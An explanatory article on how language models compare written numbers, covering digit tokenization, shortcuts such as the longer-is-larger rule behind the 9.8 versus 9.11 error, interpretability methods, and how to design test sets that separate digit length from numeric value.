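# Length heuristics and shortcuts in how language models compare numbers

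## How a language model receives and compares written numbers

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. People use these models to read invoices, sort measurements and check figures in tables, and much of that work requires deciding which of two written numbers is larger. The model receives the numbers as a sequence of text fragments with no quantities attached. It may work out the order of the two values from those fragments, or it may answer from a surface feature, such as how many digits each number has.

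Several well-known models once wrongly answered the question "Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11?", which is now the usual example of a number comparison error. Frontier models rarely get such plain comparisons wrong now, so the errors of smaller and older models are not typical of the technology as a whole. Researchers still work mostly with open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters because many of their methods need access to a model's internal values.

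### From digits to tokens

Before the model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Each token has an integer ID, which is only a label that the model uses to look up a vector, the token's embedding. In Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, the text "9" has ID 24 and the text "10" has ID 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*).

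A model learns the embedding vector for each number token from the text in which the token occurs, not from the number's value, so the vectors for 153 and 154 differ in a useful way only if the training text made them differ (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). Training does put some arithmetic information into these vectors. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a simple linear classifier used the Llama 3 embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 to recover their last digits almost without error, but the same kind of classifier did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7.

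Tokenizers differ in where they cut a number. Most build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text into a new token. Without extra rules for numbers, this method splits them inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that the tokenizer of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 lacked single tokens for some three-digit numbers, with no systematic pattern to which were missing, so two numbers of the same length could split in different places.

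Later developers set rules for splitting numbers, and two conventions now dominate. One makes every digit its own token. The other splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, leaving any one or two remaining digits as the last group. Developers can choose either convention regardless of the rest of the vocabulary. Alibaba's developers started from an OpenAI vocabulary and then split all numbers into single digits, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Meta also took 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tokenizer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999.

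*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 2 among the tokenizers that split every digit, and Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o among those that group digits by three. Both conventions remain in use. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports one digit per token for Qwen3.8 and up to three for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Anthropic does not show where its tokenizer splits numbers, but the token counts collected for *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) rise at the first digit of a long number and at every third digit after it, which is consistent with groups of three from the left.

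The same four numbers look like this under each convention:

| Written number | Digit count | Tokens in Qwen and Gemma | Token count | Tokens in Llama 3 | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 3 | `9` `9` `5` | 3 | `995` | 1 |
| 1000 | 4 | `1` `0` `0` `0` | 4 | `100` `0` | 2 |
| 9.8 | 2 | `9` `.` `8` | 3 | `9` `.` `8` | 3 |
| 9.11 | 3 | `9` `.` `1` `1` | 4 | `9` `.` `11` | 3 |

Digit count here means the number of digits in the written number, and token count means the number of pieces the tokenizer splits it into. In Qwen and Gemma, each digit adds one token, and a decimal point adds one more. In Llama 3, two numbers can have different digit counts but the same token count, as 9.8 and 9.11 do.

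Llama 3 uses the same token, with the same embedding, for the "11" in 9.11 and in "11 apples". Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or 9.8 to this kind of tokenization. In Ni's view, the model compares the final tokens, and 11 is larger than 9 or 8. Ni does not test this explanation, and it could not cover every model. Qwen's final tokens for 9.11 and 9.8 are 1 and 8, so comparing only those would give the right answer.

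Punctuation also changes where a tokenizer cuts a number. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits 8302080 into `830` `208` `0`, but it splits 8,302,080 at the commas, so the groups line up with millions, thousands and units. Singh and Strouse found that adding commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8% on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Other separators worked about as well, so the position of the cuts probably mattered more than the familiar look of the commas. These results are for addition on old models, but they show that a model's performance can depend on where the same number is cut.

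In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how their models tokenize numbers. Another 83 compared models that tokenize numbers differently without noting the difference. So when a Qwen model and a Llama model score differently on a comparison test, the gap may come from the tokenizer, the training data, or several factors at once.

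### The correct procedure

Two positive whole numbers written without leading zeros can be compared by first counting their digits. If the counts differ, the number with more digits is larger, whatever the digits are. For example, 1000 is larger than 995 because it has four digits rather than three, even though 995 begins with a larger digit. If the counts are equal, the digits are compared from the left until two differ, and the number with the larger digit there is larger. For example, 995 and 959 have the same hundreds digit, but 995 is larger because its tens digit is 9 rather than 5. Later digits can't change the result because one unit in any place is worth more than all the digits to its right combined.

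Decimals need one more rule. The parts before the point come first, and the whole-number procedure applies to them. If they differ, the comparison is over. If they match, the digits after the point are compared from the left, with a zero filling any place where one of the numbers has run out of digits. For 9.8 and 9.11:

1. The parts before the point are 9 and 9, which match.
2. The first digits after the point are 8 and 1. Eight tenths is more than one tenth, so 9.8 is larger.

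The number 9.8 is greater than 9.11 because its tenths digit is larger, so the second 1 in 9.11 doesn't affect the comparison. Writing 9.8 as 9.80 gives the same result in a more familiar form, since 9.80 is more than 9.11. The number of digits after the decimal point doesn't matter.

Some of these steps are harder than others to carry out from the token sequence. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. When it reaches the first token of 1000, the text so far does not determine whether that token stands for a single unit, a thousand or a million. Comparing only the first tokens of 1000 and 995 would give the wrong answer under both conventions, since Qwen would compare 1 with 9 and Llama 3 would compare 100 with 995. The model needs the length of each number to correct this, and the length is available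 only where the number ends. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, points out that when digits are grouped from the left, the fourth digit from the left always falls in the second token, but finding the token that holds, say, the thousands digit requires the length of the whole number.

The value of a whole number's first digit depends on how many digits follow it, but after a decimal point the first digit is always tenths and the second always hundredths. To handle both cases, a model has to use the number of digits before the point and ignore the number of digits after it.

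### Cues, shortcuts and genuine comparison

A cue is any feature of the input that at least sometimes predicts the right answer, such as digit count, token count or the size of the first digit. A shortcut is a rule, based on a cue, that gives right answers on some of the inputs a task covers and fails on others. For example, the longer-is-larger rule always picks the number written with more digits, which gives the right answer for 995 and 1000 but the wrong one for 9.8 and 9.11.

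A model genuinely compares two numbers when its answer depends on the digits and their places. Such a model is right across the whole range of the task, and rewriting a number without changing its value, such as 9.8 as 9.80, does not change its answer.

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the task. If a test contains only pairs of whole numbers with different digit counts, picking the number with more digits is the first step of the correct procedure and never fails. The same rule becomes a shortcut once the test includes decimals, or pairs of equal length, for which it gives no answer. Evidence that a model uses digit count therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is doing anything wrong.

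A wrong answer can also be consistent with more than one shortcut. Whole-number reading treats the digits after the point as an integer, so 9.11 is judged larger than 9.8 because 11 is larger than 8. The longer-is-larger rule gives the same wrong answer. The two shortcuts give different answers for 9.8 and 9.05. The longer-is-larger rule picks 9.05, while whole-number reading treats 05 as 5 and picks 9.8, which is correct even though the method is faulty.

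A right answer alone does not show which procedure produced it. If a Llama 3 model says 1000 is larger than 995, it could have followed the correct procedure, picked the number with more digits, or picked the number with more tokens. Any of the three would also give a perfect score on a thousand such pairs. To tell such procedures apart, researchers choose the pairs carefully, examine the model's internal values, or do both.

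### How experimenters read a model's answer and its internal values

The standard behavioural test is a forced choice between two answer tokens. The experimenter labels the two numbers A and B and asks which is larger. The model scores every possible next token, and the experimenter compares only the scores of "A" and "B". With labels, the choice is visible at the first answer token. If the model instead replied with the number itself, it would produce `9` and then `.` for both 9.8 and 9.11, so the choice would be visible only at the third token.

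Each pair of numbers should appear in both orders. Cacioli did this over 900 trials with whole numbers. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters chose correctly at least 99.9% of the time. The smaller Phi-3.5-mini and the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has no training in following instructions, performed at chance because they chose by position regardless of the numbers. The gap between the two scores is also useful because it still varies when every answer is right.

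Some experiments score whole answer strings instead of labels. Token count can then affect the result, because a string with more tokens tends to have a lower total probability. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) therefore uses the average log-probability per token. Its authors acknowledge that averaging reduces the effect of answer length but may not remove it.

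The remaining methods work on hidden states. A model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers in each vector. The last `0` in 1000 has the same embedding as any other `0`, but a few layers later its hidden state can carry information about the whole number, including its length.

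A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from a language model's hidden states. To look for magnitude, an experimenter might ask a language model which number is larger in many pairs, record the hidden state at the end of each question, fit a weighted sum of its values that predicts the correct answer, and test it on new pairs. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that such probes recovered the correct order of numbers written in different notations much more accurately than the models' own answers did.

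That result also shows the limit of probing, because the models' answers did not make full use of information that was in their hidden states. Baeumel and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not prove the information absent, and that a probe measures only whether a property is decodable. A successful probe for digit count or for value therefore does not show which of them the answer depended on.

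To find out which parts of a model contribute to comparing numbers, an experimenter has to change something inside the model. Ablation switches off a chosen part and measures what the model loses. Suppose that switching off one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, leaves a model correct on 995 against 1000 but makes it fail on 995 against 959. The head then contributes to comparing the digits of numbers of equal length, but the model can compare lengths without it.

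Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. An experimenter might run the question "Which is larger, 412 or 358?" and then the same question with 958 in place of 358. Copying the second number's hidden state at one layer from the 958 run into the 358 run may change the answer from 412 to the second number. If it does, the copied values contain information the answer depends on. If copying the same position at a later layer has no effect, the model has probably moved the information elsewhere by then. Cacioli also uses the term "activation patching", but for adding a fixed direction to the hidden states rather than copying values from another run.

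Patching is simplest when the two prompts have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Replacing 358 with 958 keeps the token count the same under either convention. Replacing 9.8 with 9.11 keeps it the same in Llama 3 but changes it in Qwen, and replacing 995 with 1000 changes it in both. Pairs of unequal length are therefore harder to patch, although they matter most for questions about digit count.

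## When digit count predicts value and when it misleads

Counting digits works as the first step in comparing positive whole numbers without leading zeros because the number with more digits is always larger. The largest number with n digits is 10ⁿ − 1, and the smallest with n + 1 digits is 10ⁿ. For n = 3, these are 999 and 1000. Each further digit raises the minimum again, so the rule holds however much the digit counts differ.

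The same is true in binary or any other whole-number base. Rigo and Stipulanti (2021) explain in *Automatic sequences* that m is smaller than n exactly when the numeral for m comes first in radix order, which sorts by length and then digit by digit. Counting digits is a quick way of comparing them. Lucier, in *Proximity Inversion Functions on the Non-Negative Integers*, treats missing places as zeros, so the highest place where two numbers differ always decides the comparison. For example, 995 becomes 0995, which is smaller than 1000 because its thousands digit is 0 rather than 1.

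Comparing lengths is a correct method for whole numbers with different digit counts, so a perfect score on such pairs can't expose a shortcut, although Singhvi calls reliance on length a "shortcut" there in *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*. The model tested, Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT, did not apply the method consistently. When asked whether one number was greater than another, it was right 99% of the time when the answer was yes and 71% when the answer was no. A length rule would have scored 100% on both, so these errors suggest a preference for "Yes". Frontier models now make almost no errors of this kind.

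Length can also be hard for a model to use. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models, including GPT-4o, for the larger of two whole numbers. The models did better when the numbers had equal digit counts and shared their first few digits than when the digit counts often differed. A model that could count digits reliably should show the opposite pattern. When asked only how many digits a number had, Alibaba's Qwen2 fell from almost 100% accuracy on the shortest numbers to below 5% on the longest.

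### Where the rule fails

In each pair below, the second number has more digits, but it is not larger.

| Case | Pair | Digit counts | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals | 9.8 and 9.11 | 2 and 3 | 9.8 |
| Trailing zeros after the point | 9.8 and 9.80 | 2 and 3 | Equal |
| Leading zeros | 12 and 007 | 2 and 3 | 12 |
| Negative numbers | −5 and −100 | 1 and 3 | −5 |
| Scientific notation | 580 and 5.7 × 10² | 3 and 5 | 580 |
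| Fractions | 1/4 and 1/35 | 2 and 3 | 1/4 |
| Measurement units | 1.2 m and 110 cm | 2 and 3 | 1.2 m |

More digits still means a larger value when all the numbers have the same number of decimal places, as prices usually do. Removing the point from 12.30 and 9.50 multiplies both by 100, which gives the whole numbers 1230 and 950 without changing which is larger. A price below 1, such as 0.50, can have as many digits as a larger price, such as 9.50, but never more.

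Adding a zero to the end of 98 makes the number ten times larger, but adding a zero to the end of 9.8 adds a digit without changing the value. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports a small test that removed trailing zeros, so that 1.230 became 1.23. This changed the choices of Qwen3-4B-Base in only 1.7% of the 840 affected examples, which is some evidence that the model was not relying heavily on the total number of digits.

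When two negative whole numbers have different digit counts, the one with fewer digits is larger, which is the reverse of the rule for positive whole numbers. In fractions, extra digits in the numerator tend to raise the value and extra digits in the denominator tend to lower it, so the total digit count is a poor guide to the value.

In scientific notation, the exponent determines how many digits come before the decimal point when the number is written out. Both 5.7 × 10² and 580 have three, so comparing them depends on their leading digits. The models in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* made no errors when both numbers used the same notation. With one number in each notation, open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94%. These models are well behind the current frontier, and their errors alone do not show that they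 were counting digits.

### What a length-only rule would score

Suppose a rule picks the number with more digits as the larger and guesses at random when the digit counts are equal. On positive whole numbers, its expected accuracy is the share of pairs with different digit counts plus half the share with equal counts. That accuracy depends heavily on how the experimenter samples the numbers.

One common choice is to draw both numbers uniformly from 1 to 999. That range contains 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 900 three-digit numbers, so:

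- Probability of equal digit counts: (9² + 90² + 900²) / 999² = 818,181 / 998,001 ≈ 0.820
- Probability of different digit counts: 1 − 0.820 = 0.180
- Expected score: 0.180 + 0.820 / 2 = 0.590, or 59%

The score is low because 90% of the numbers have three digits, so most pairs have equal digit counts. Widening the range barely raises the score. For numbers from 1 to 10ᵏ − 1, the probability of equal digit counts approaches 9/11 as k grows, so the score approaches 13/22, or about 59%.

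The result is very different if the experimenter picks each number by first drawing its digit count uniformly from one to four and then drawing a number of that length. Digit counts then match in only a quarter of pairs, so the score is 3/4 + 1/8 = 87.5%. With k possible digit counts, the score is 1 − 1/(2k), or 95% for k = 10.

Yang and colleagues used another scheme, in which one number has L digits and the other's digit count is drawn uniformly from L/2 to L. For L = 10 there are six possible digit counts, so on average one pair in six has equal lengths, and the length-only rule scores about 92%. For L = 100 the rule scores about 99%, so a model could do very well on such a test without comparing any digits.

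The decimals x.a and x.bc have the same whole-number part, x. If a, b and c can each be any digit from 1 to 9, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 such pairs for each x.

- If b is greater than a, the longer number is larger. This covers 36 of the 81 combinations of a and b.
- If b equals a, the longer number is still larger, because c adds at least one hundredth. This covers 9 combinations.
- If b is less than a, the shorter number is larger. This covers the other 36 combinations.

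The longer number is larger in 45 × 9 = 405 of the 729 pairs, or 56%. This is more than half only because of pairs such as 9.4 and 9.47, where the longer number repeats the shorter one's digits and adds another. Such pairs become rarer as the shorter number gains decimal places. When a number with two decimal places is compared with one that has three, the longer number is larger in only 50.6% of pairs, whereas with whole numbers of unequal length it is always larger.

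### Which length?

"Length" can refer to at least five counts. The table lists them for a few numbers, with token counts for Qwen and Llama 3.

| Written number | Characters | Digits | Digits before the point | Decimal places | Tokens (Qwen) | Tokens (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 9.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
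| 9.11 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 12.300 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Only the number of digits before the decimal point reliably indicates a number's size. A positive number with n + 1 digits before the point is at least 10ⁿ, and one with n digits is below 10ⁿ, whatever follows the point. The number of decimal places shows only how precisely someone wrote the number.

Token count can be a much weaker cue than digit count. Every whole number from 1 to 999 is a single token in Llama 3, so a rule that compares token counts would guess on every pair and score 50%. In Qwen, where each digit is a token, the same rule would score 59%. If digit counts are drawn uniformly from one to four, only the four-digit numbers take more than one token in Llama 3, so the rule would score about 69% there and 87.5% in Qwen.

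Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "length". When Yang and colleagues set the length of a test question, they count the digits in the longest part of a number, so 262.534 has length 3. But in their task of stating a number's length, the correct answer for 262.534 is 6, the total number of digits. Two decimals can match on the first measure and differ on the second. For example, 12.34 and 4.56 both have two digits in their longest part, but 12.34 has four digits in total and 4.56 has three.

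### Wrong rules that look alike

Much of the vocabulary for errors with decimals comes from research on schoolchildren. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* groups children by whether they tend to choose the longer or the shorter decimal, and then by the reasoning behind the choice. Three of the resulting rules matter for language models:

- **Longer-is-larger** leads a child to pick 0.021 over 0.21, just because it has more digits.
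- **Whole-number reading** makes 0.21 and 0.0021 equal, because 21 and 0021 are the same whole number.
- **Shorter-is-larger** picks the number with fewer digits. Some children reach it by reasoning that tenths are bigger than hundredths, so 0.4 must be larger than 0.83.

The Melbourne researchers count whole-number reading as one form of longer-is-larger behaviour, since it usually favours the longer decimal.

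Nicholson, Boneh and colleagues (2001), in *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation in an Intelligent Tutoring Application*, list six types of decimal pair from a test that diagnoses children's misconceptions. Applying the three rules to their example pairs gives the following results, with the larger number first:

| Pair | Longer-is-larger | Whole-number reading | Shorter-is-larger |
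|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.35 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 0.452 and 0.45 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | No answer | Right | No answer |
| 0.42 and 0.35 | No answer | Right | No answer |

Longer-is-larger and whole-number reading give the same answer on all four pairs of unequal length. They also do so on all 729 pairs in the calculation above, because a two-digit whole number without zeros is always greater than a one-digit one. A model that gets every pair wrong when the shorter number is larger could therefore be following either rule. Changing 4.08 to 4.05 would distinguish the two rules, for the same reason that 9.8 and 9.05 do.

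Treating the shorter decimal as the larger one can look like understanding, because it gives the right answer for pairs such as 0.4 and 0.35 or 9.8 and 9.11. Nicholson and colleagues describe students who chose 0.4 over 0.35 because they knew that 1/4 is greater than 1/35. They also tended to choose 0.3 over 0.4 for the same reason.

Some children follow another variant that is harder to catch. They choose the longer decimal as the larger unless it has a zero right after the point, which they know makes it small. They get every pair in the table right except 0.4 and 0.35. These children, or a model that behaved the same way, could score nearly perfectly on a test with few pairs of that type.

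### Cues that travel with length

A model whose answers match digit count may be using another cue that varies with it, such as the first digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* defines each cue as a difference between the two numbers. For 12.300 and 9.5, the difference in digit count is 5 − 2 = 3, which favours 12.300, while the difference in first digit is 1 − 9 = −8, which favours 9.5.

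Among whole numbers with the same digit count, each first digit from 1 to 9 is equally common. Two such numbers have different first digits in 8/9 of pairs, and the one with the larger first digit is always larger. A rule that picks the number with the larger first digit, and guesses when the first digits match, therefore scores 17/18, or 94%. When the digit counts differ, the first digit doesn't help, and the rule scores 50%. The overall scores below count a pair of identical numbers as a guess.

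| How the whole numbers are drawn | Length only | First digit only | Length, then first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from 1 to 999 | 59% | 86% | 95% |
| Digit count uniform from one to four | 87.5% | 61% | 99% |

Which cue looks stronger therefore depends on how the experimenter samples the numbers. A model that used only digit count and the first digit would still score at least 95% under either sampling scheme.

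A preference for the second number can also look like a preference for the longer one. In the question "Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11?", the longer number comes second, so a model that always picks the second number gives the same wrong answer as one that counts digits. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the older Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number when the two numbers were in different notations. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B-Base, which kept the same choice in 93.9% of 5,000 comparisons with units when the researchers swapped the order.

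Digit count also correlates with how far apart two values are. Whole numbers with equal digit counts always differ by a factor of less than ten, while those whose digit counts differ by two or more always differ by a factor of more than ten. Models often compare close values less accurately. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), an experimental model compared three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy when one was half the other, but with only 68% accuracy when they differed by a fifteenth. Digit count could not have caused that drop, because every number had three digits.

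If a model does better on whole numbers with different digit counts, the reason may be that their values are usually further apart. There are exceptions, though. The numbers 999 and 1000 have different digit counts but differ by only 0.1%, while 100 and 999 have the same digit count and differ by a factor of almost ten.

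## Building test sets that separate length from value

Digit count tends to vary with other cues, so a good test set makes them vary separately. Its most useful items are conflict pairs, where a cue and the true values point to different answers. For example, 9.8 and 9.11 are a conflict pair for digit count because 9.11 has more digits but is smaller.

### Crossing length with the answer

The basic design uses equal numbers of pairs from three groups:

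| Group | Example | Larger | Longer-is-larger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer number is larger | 9.3 and 9.48 | 9.48 | Right |
| Longer number is smaller | 9.5 and 9.32 | 9.5 | Wrong |
| Equal length | 9.51 and 9.33 | 9.51 | Guesses |

The two numbers differ by 0.18 in every row, so a model that compares values should do about equally well on all three groups. A model that follows the longer-is-larger rule would score 100%, 0% and 50%. The 0% is the most informative score because a model that can't compare numbers would score about 50% on every group, whereas a score far below 50% points to a consistent wrong rule.

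When positive whole numbers are written in the usual way, the longer one is always larger, so the designer has to add decimals, negative numbers or another notation to create pairs in which the longer number is smaller.

The same two decimal values can be written to fit all three groups. In 9.5 and 9.32 the longer number is smaller, in 9.50 and 9.32 the lengths are equal, and in 9.500 and 9.32 the longer number is larger. If a model changes its answer between these versions, the cause must be how the numbers are written. However, trailing zeros could act as a separate cue, so the test set also needs pairs without them.

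### Order and wording

Showing each pair in both orders guards against the model's preference for one position. The experimenter can count a pair as answered only when the model picks the same number in both orders, and report the remaining pairs separately as order-dependent.

In a test set of yes-or-no questions, half of the correct answers should be yes. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a mental shortcut would make an arithmetic problem much faster to solve. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answered yes to all 251 problems and still scored 66%, because about two-thirds of the problems had such a shortcut. On a balanced set it would have scored 50%. Number comparisons are easy to balance, since "Is 9.8 larger than 9.11?" and "Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?" have opposite answers.

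The test set should also include questions about which number is smaller. Given 9.11 and 9.8, a model that assumes longer numbers are larger picks 9.11 as the larger and 9.8 as the smaller, while a model that tends to name the longer number picks 9.11 both times.

The wording of a question can also determine whether an error shows up. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) describes a British survey that gave 15-year-olds the decimals 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. When asked for the largest, 61% answered correctly, but only 37% could identify the smallest. Reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number gives the right answer for the largest, since 625 is the largest whole number, but the wrong answer for the smallest, since 5 is the smallest. 22% chose 0.5 as the smallest, and another 34% chose 0.625, an error that had surprised the survey team.

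### Matching the distance between values

To separate the effect of digit count from that of distance, an experimenter needs a measure of how far apart two values are, such as the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the quotient of the larger number and the smaller. In base 10, it is about 0.02 for 98 and 103, which differ in digit count, and about 0.90 for 120 and 960, which don't. If a model did better on the first pair than on the second, greater distance could not be the reason.

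A full test needs pairs of equal and unequal length at every log ratio it covers. One way to get them is to generate many candidate pairs, sort them into narrow bands of log ratio, and draw as many equal-length pairs as unequal-length pairs from each band. With whole numbers, this works only when the digit counts differ by at most one, because a larger difference always makes the ratio too large for any equal-length pair to match.

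Matching pairs on the difference between their numbers is not enough, because their ratios can still differ. García-Orza, Gutiérrez-Cordero and colleagues (2022), in *Length is not all that matters*, asked people to pick the larger of two whole numbers. The longer whole number is always larger, so the researchers made length conflict with the first digit instead. The longer number starts with the larger digit in 2384 and 107, but with the smaller digit in 2675 and 398. The difference is 2277 in both pairs, but the ratio is about 22 in the first and about 7 in the second. Across the pairs in the first two experiments, ratio and first-digit agreement had a correlation of 0.90.

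The researchers could not have avoided this by choosing better numbers. A number's size depends on its digit count and its leading digits, so the log ratio is the sum of two parts:

- **2384 and 107:** (4 − 3) + log₁₀(2.384 / 1.07) ≈ 1 + 0.35 = 1.35
- **2675 and 398:** (4 − 3) + log₁₀(2.675 / 3.98) ≈ 1 − 0.17 = 0.83

When one number has exactly one more digit than the other, the ratio of the longer to the shorter is above ten if the longer number starts with the larger digit and below ten if it starts with the smaller. A designer can separate the ratio from the first digits only by varying the difference in digit count. For example, 2140 and 96 have almost the same ratio as 2384 and 107, but 2140 has two more digits than 96 and starts with a smaller digit, while 2384 has one more digit than 107 and starts with a larger one. Decimals with the same whole-number part avoid the problem, because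 extra digits after the point don't add powers of ten.

García-Orza and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of conflict between first digit and length from the effect of the ratio between the numbers. People were about 10 to 16 milliseconds slower when the first digit conflicted with length. Ratio did not explain this delay in the first two experiments, but both factors had an effect in the third.

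The third experiment also showed that the delay depends on the mix of items. The delay was 24 milliseconds when half of the pairs had equal lengths. When every pair had unequal lengths, so that length alone was enough to answer, it fell to 5 milliseconds and was no longer statistically significant. A language model that gets each question in a fresh prompt can't adapt to the mix this way. But worked examples in the prompt could have a similar effect, so they need the same balance as the test questions.

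### Separating digits from characters and tokens

A number with more digits is usually wider on the page. Neumann and Pinhas separated digit count from width in *Early neurophysiological signatures of multi-digit number length encoding* by drawing scribbled lines on both sides of each number, so that every image had the same total width. Each number repeated a single digit, as in 77 or 4444. In the first experiment, 27 students judged whether that digit was larger or smaller than the 5 in 555, ignoring the number's length.

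In this task, length can conflict with the correct answer even in whole numbers. The correct response to 77 is "larger", although 77 is shorter than 555. Students took 512 milliseconds on average when length and digit conflicted and 504 when they agreed. Brain recordings also showed a response to digit count within 120 to 150 milliseconds. Overall width could not explain this response, but the students might have been registering the number of separate symbols rather than the length of a numeral.

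One later brain response also seemed to reflect the conflict, but the effect was not statistically significant after Neumann and Pinhas controlled for the logarithm of the numerical distance. Pinhas cautions that the findings may not extend to everyday numbers with mixed digits (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists found a split-second shortcut your brain takes when reading numbers*).

For a language model, the closest equivalents of physical width are character count and token count. The table shows how much each count differs between the two numbers in a pair:

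| Pair | Digits | Characters | Tokens (Qwen) | Tokens (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 and 103 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 980 and 1030 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 980 and 1,030 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.8 and 9.1123 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

For Llama 3, the most useful comparison is between the pairs (98, 103) and (980, 1030). Both pairs have the same log ratio and the same difference in digit count, but only 980 and 1030 differ in token count. If Llama 3 did consistently better on pairs like (980, 1030), that would suggest it uses token count. In Qwen, every character in these numbers is its own token, so pairs like these can't separate the effect of character count from that of token count. Adding a comma, as in 1,030, does separate both from digit count.

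### A three-pair test for the rule in use

Three pairs are enough to give the correct procedure and three common wrong rules different patterns of answers:

| Rule | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 or 9.07 | 9.2 or 9.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comparison | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.35 |
| Longer-is-larger | 9.11 | 9.07 | 9.35 |
| Whole-number reading | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.35 |
| Shorter-is-larger | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The pair 9.8 and 9.07, like 9.8 and 9.05, separates the longer-is-larger rule from whole-number reading. A model that always picks the shorter decimal would get both of these pairs right, but it would get 9.2 and 9.35 wrong.

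These pairs also need to be tested in both orders. In the order shown, a model that always picks the second number produces the longer-is-larger pattern, and one that always picks the first produces the shorter-is-larger pattern.

Other rules can produce the same patterns. A model that picks the longer decimal unless it has a zero right after the point gives the same three answers as whole-number reading. Adding the pair 9.3 and 9.07 separates the two rules, since the first picks 9.3 and whole-number reading picks 9.07 (7 is larger than 3). A model that compares only the tenths gives all three correct answers, but it would have to guess between 9.47 and 9.423, where the tenths match.

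A real test needs many pairs of each kind, because a model that guesses at random has a 50% chance of matching one of the four patterns on three questions. The designer can generate more by keeping the whole-number part the same and changing the decimals:

- **Like 9.8 and 9.11:** the shorter number has the larger tenths digit, and the longer number's tenths digit is not zero.
- **Like 9.8 and 9.07:** the longer number has a zero in the tenths place, and its hundredths digit is smaller than the other number's tenths digit.
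- **Like 9.2 and 9.35:** the longer number has the larger tenths digit.

The next table shows how reliable the diagnosis becomes with more pairs. It assumes that answers to different pairs are independent. To diagnose a rule, a minimum number of answers must match it for each kind of pair. The last column also assumes that a model follows one rule but departs from it on 10% of pairs.

| Pairs of each kind | Minimum matching the rule | Random guesser fits one of the four rules | Rule-follower fits its own rule |
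|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.6% | 77% |
| 20 | 15 | Under 0.01% | 97% |

Twenty pairs of each of the three kinds are a reasonable minimum. Asking about each pair in both orders and with both wordings, "larger" and "smaller", makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 questions. Repeating an identical question adds no information if the experimenter reads the model's answer scores directly, because the scores should be the same each time.

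Measuring accuracy takes more pairs than diagnosing a rule. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 pairs and about 4 points with 500. Detecting a difference of a few points between groups therefore takes many hundreds of pairs in each.

### The Decimal Comparison Test

Researchers at the University of Melbourne used the same approach to diagnose misconceptions in schoolchildren. In their Decimal Comparison Test, pupils circle the larger number in each pair. The full version has 30 pairs. The diagnosis uses 24 of them, with three to five pairs from each of the six types listed earlier. A pupil scores "high" on a type with at most one error and "low" with at most one correct answer.

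Two of the six types of pair sort pupils into broad groups. Pupils who score low on pairs like 4.8 and 4.63 but high on pairs like 5.736 and 5.62 tend to think longer decimals are larger. Those with the opposite pattern tend to think shorter decimals are larger, and those who score high on both are "apparent experts". The other four types identify pupils' reasoning more precisely. The University of Melbourne's *Using Decimal Comparison Tests* describes a quick version with 13 pairs that gives only the broad groups.

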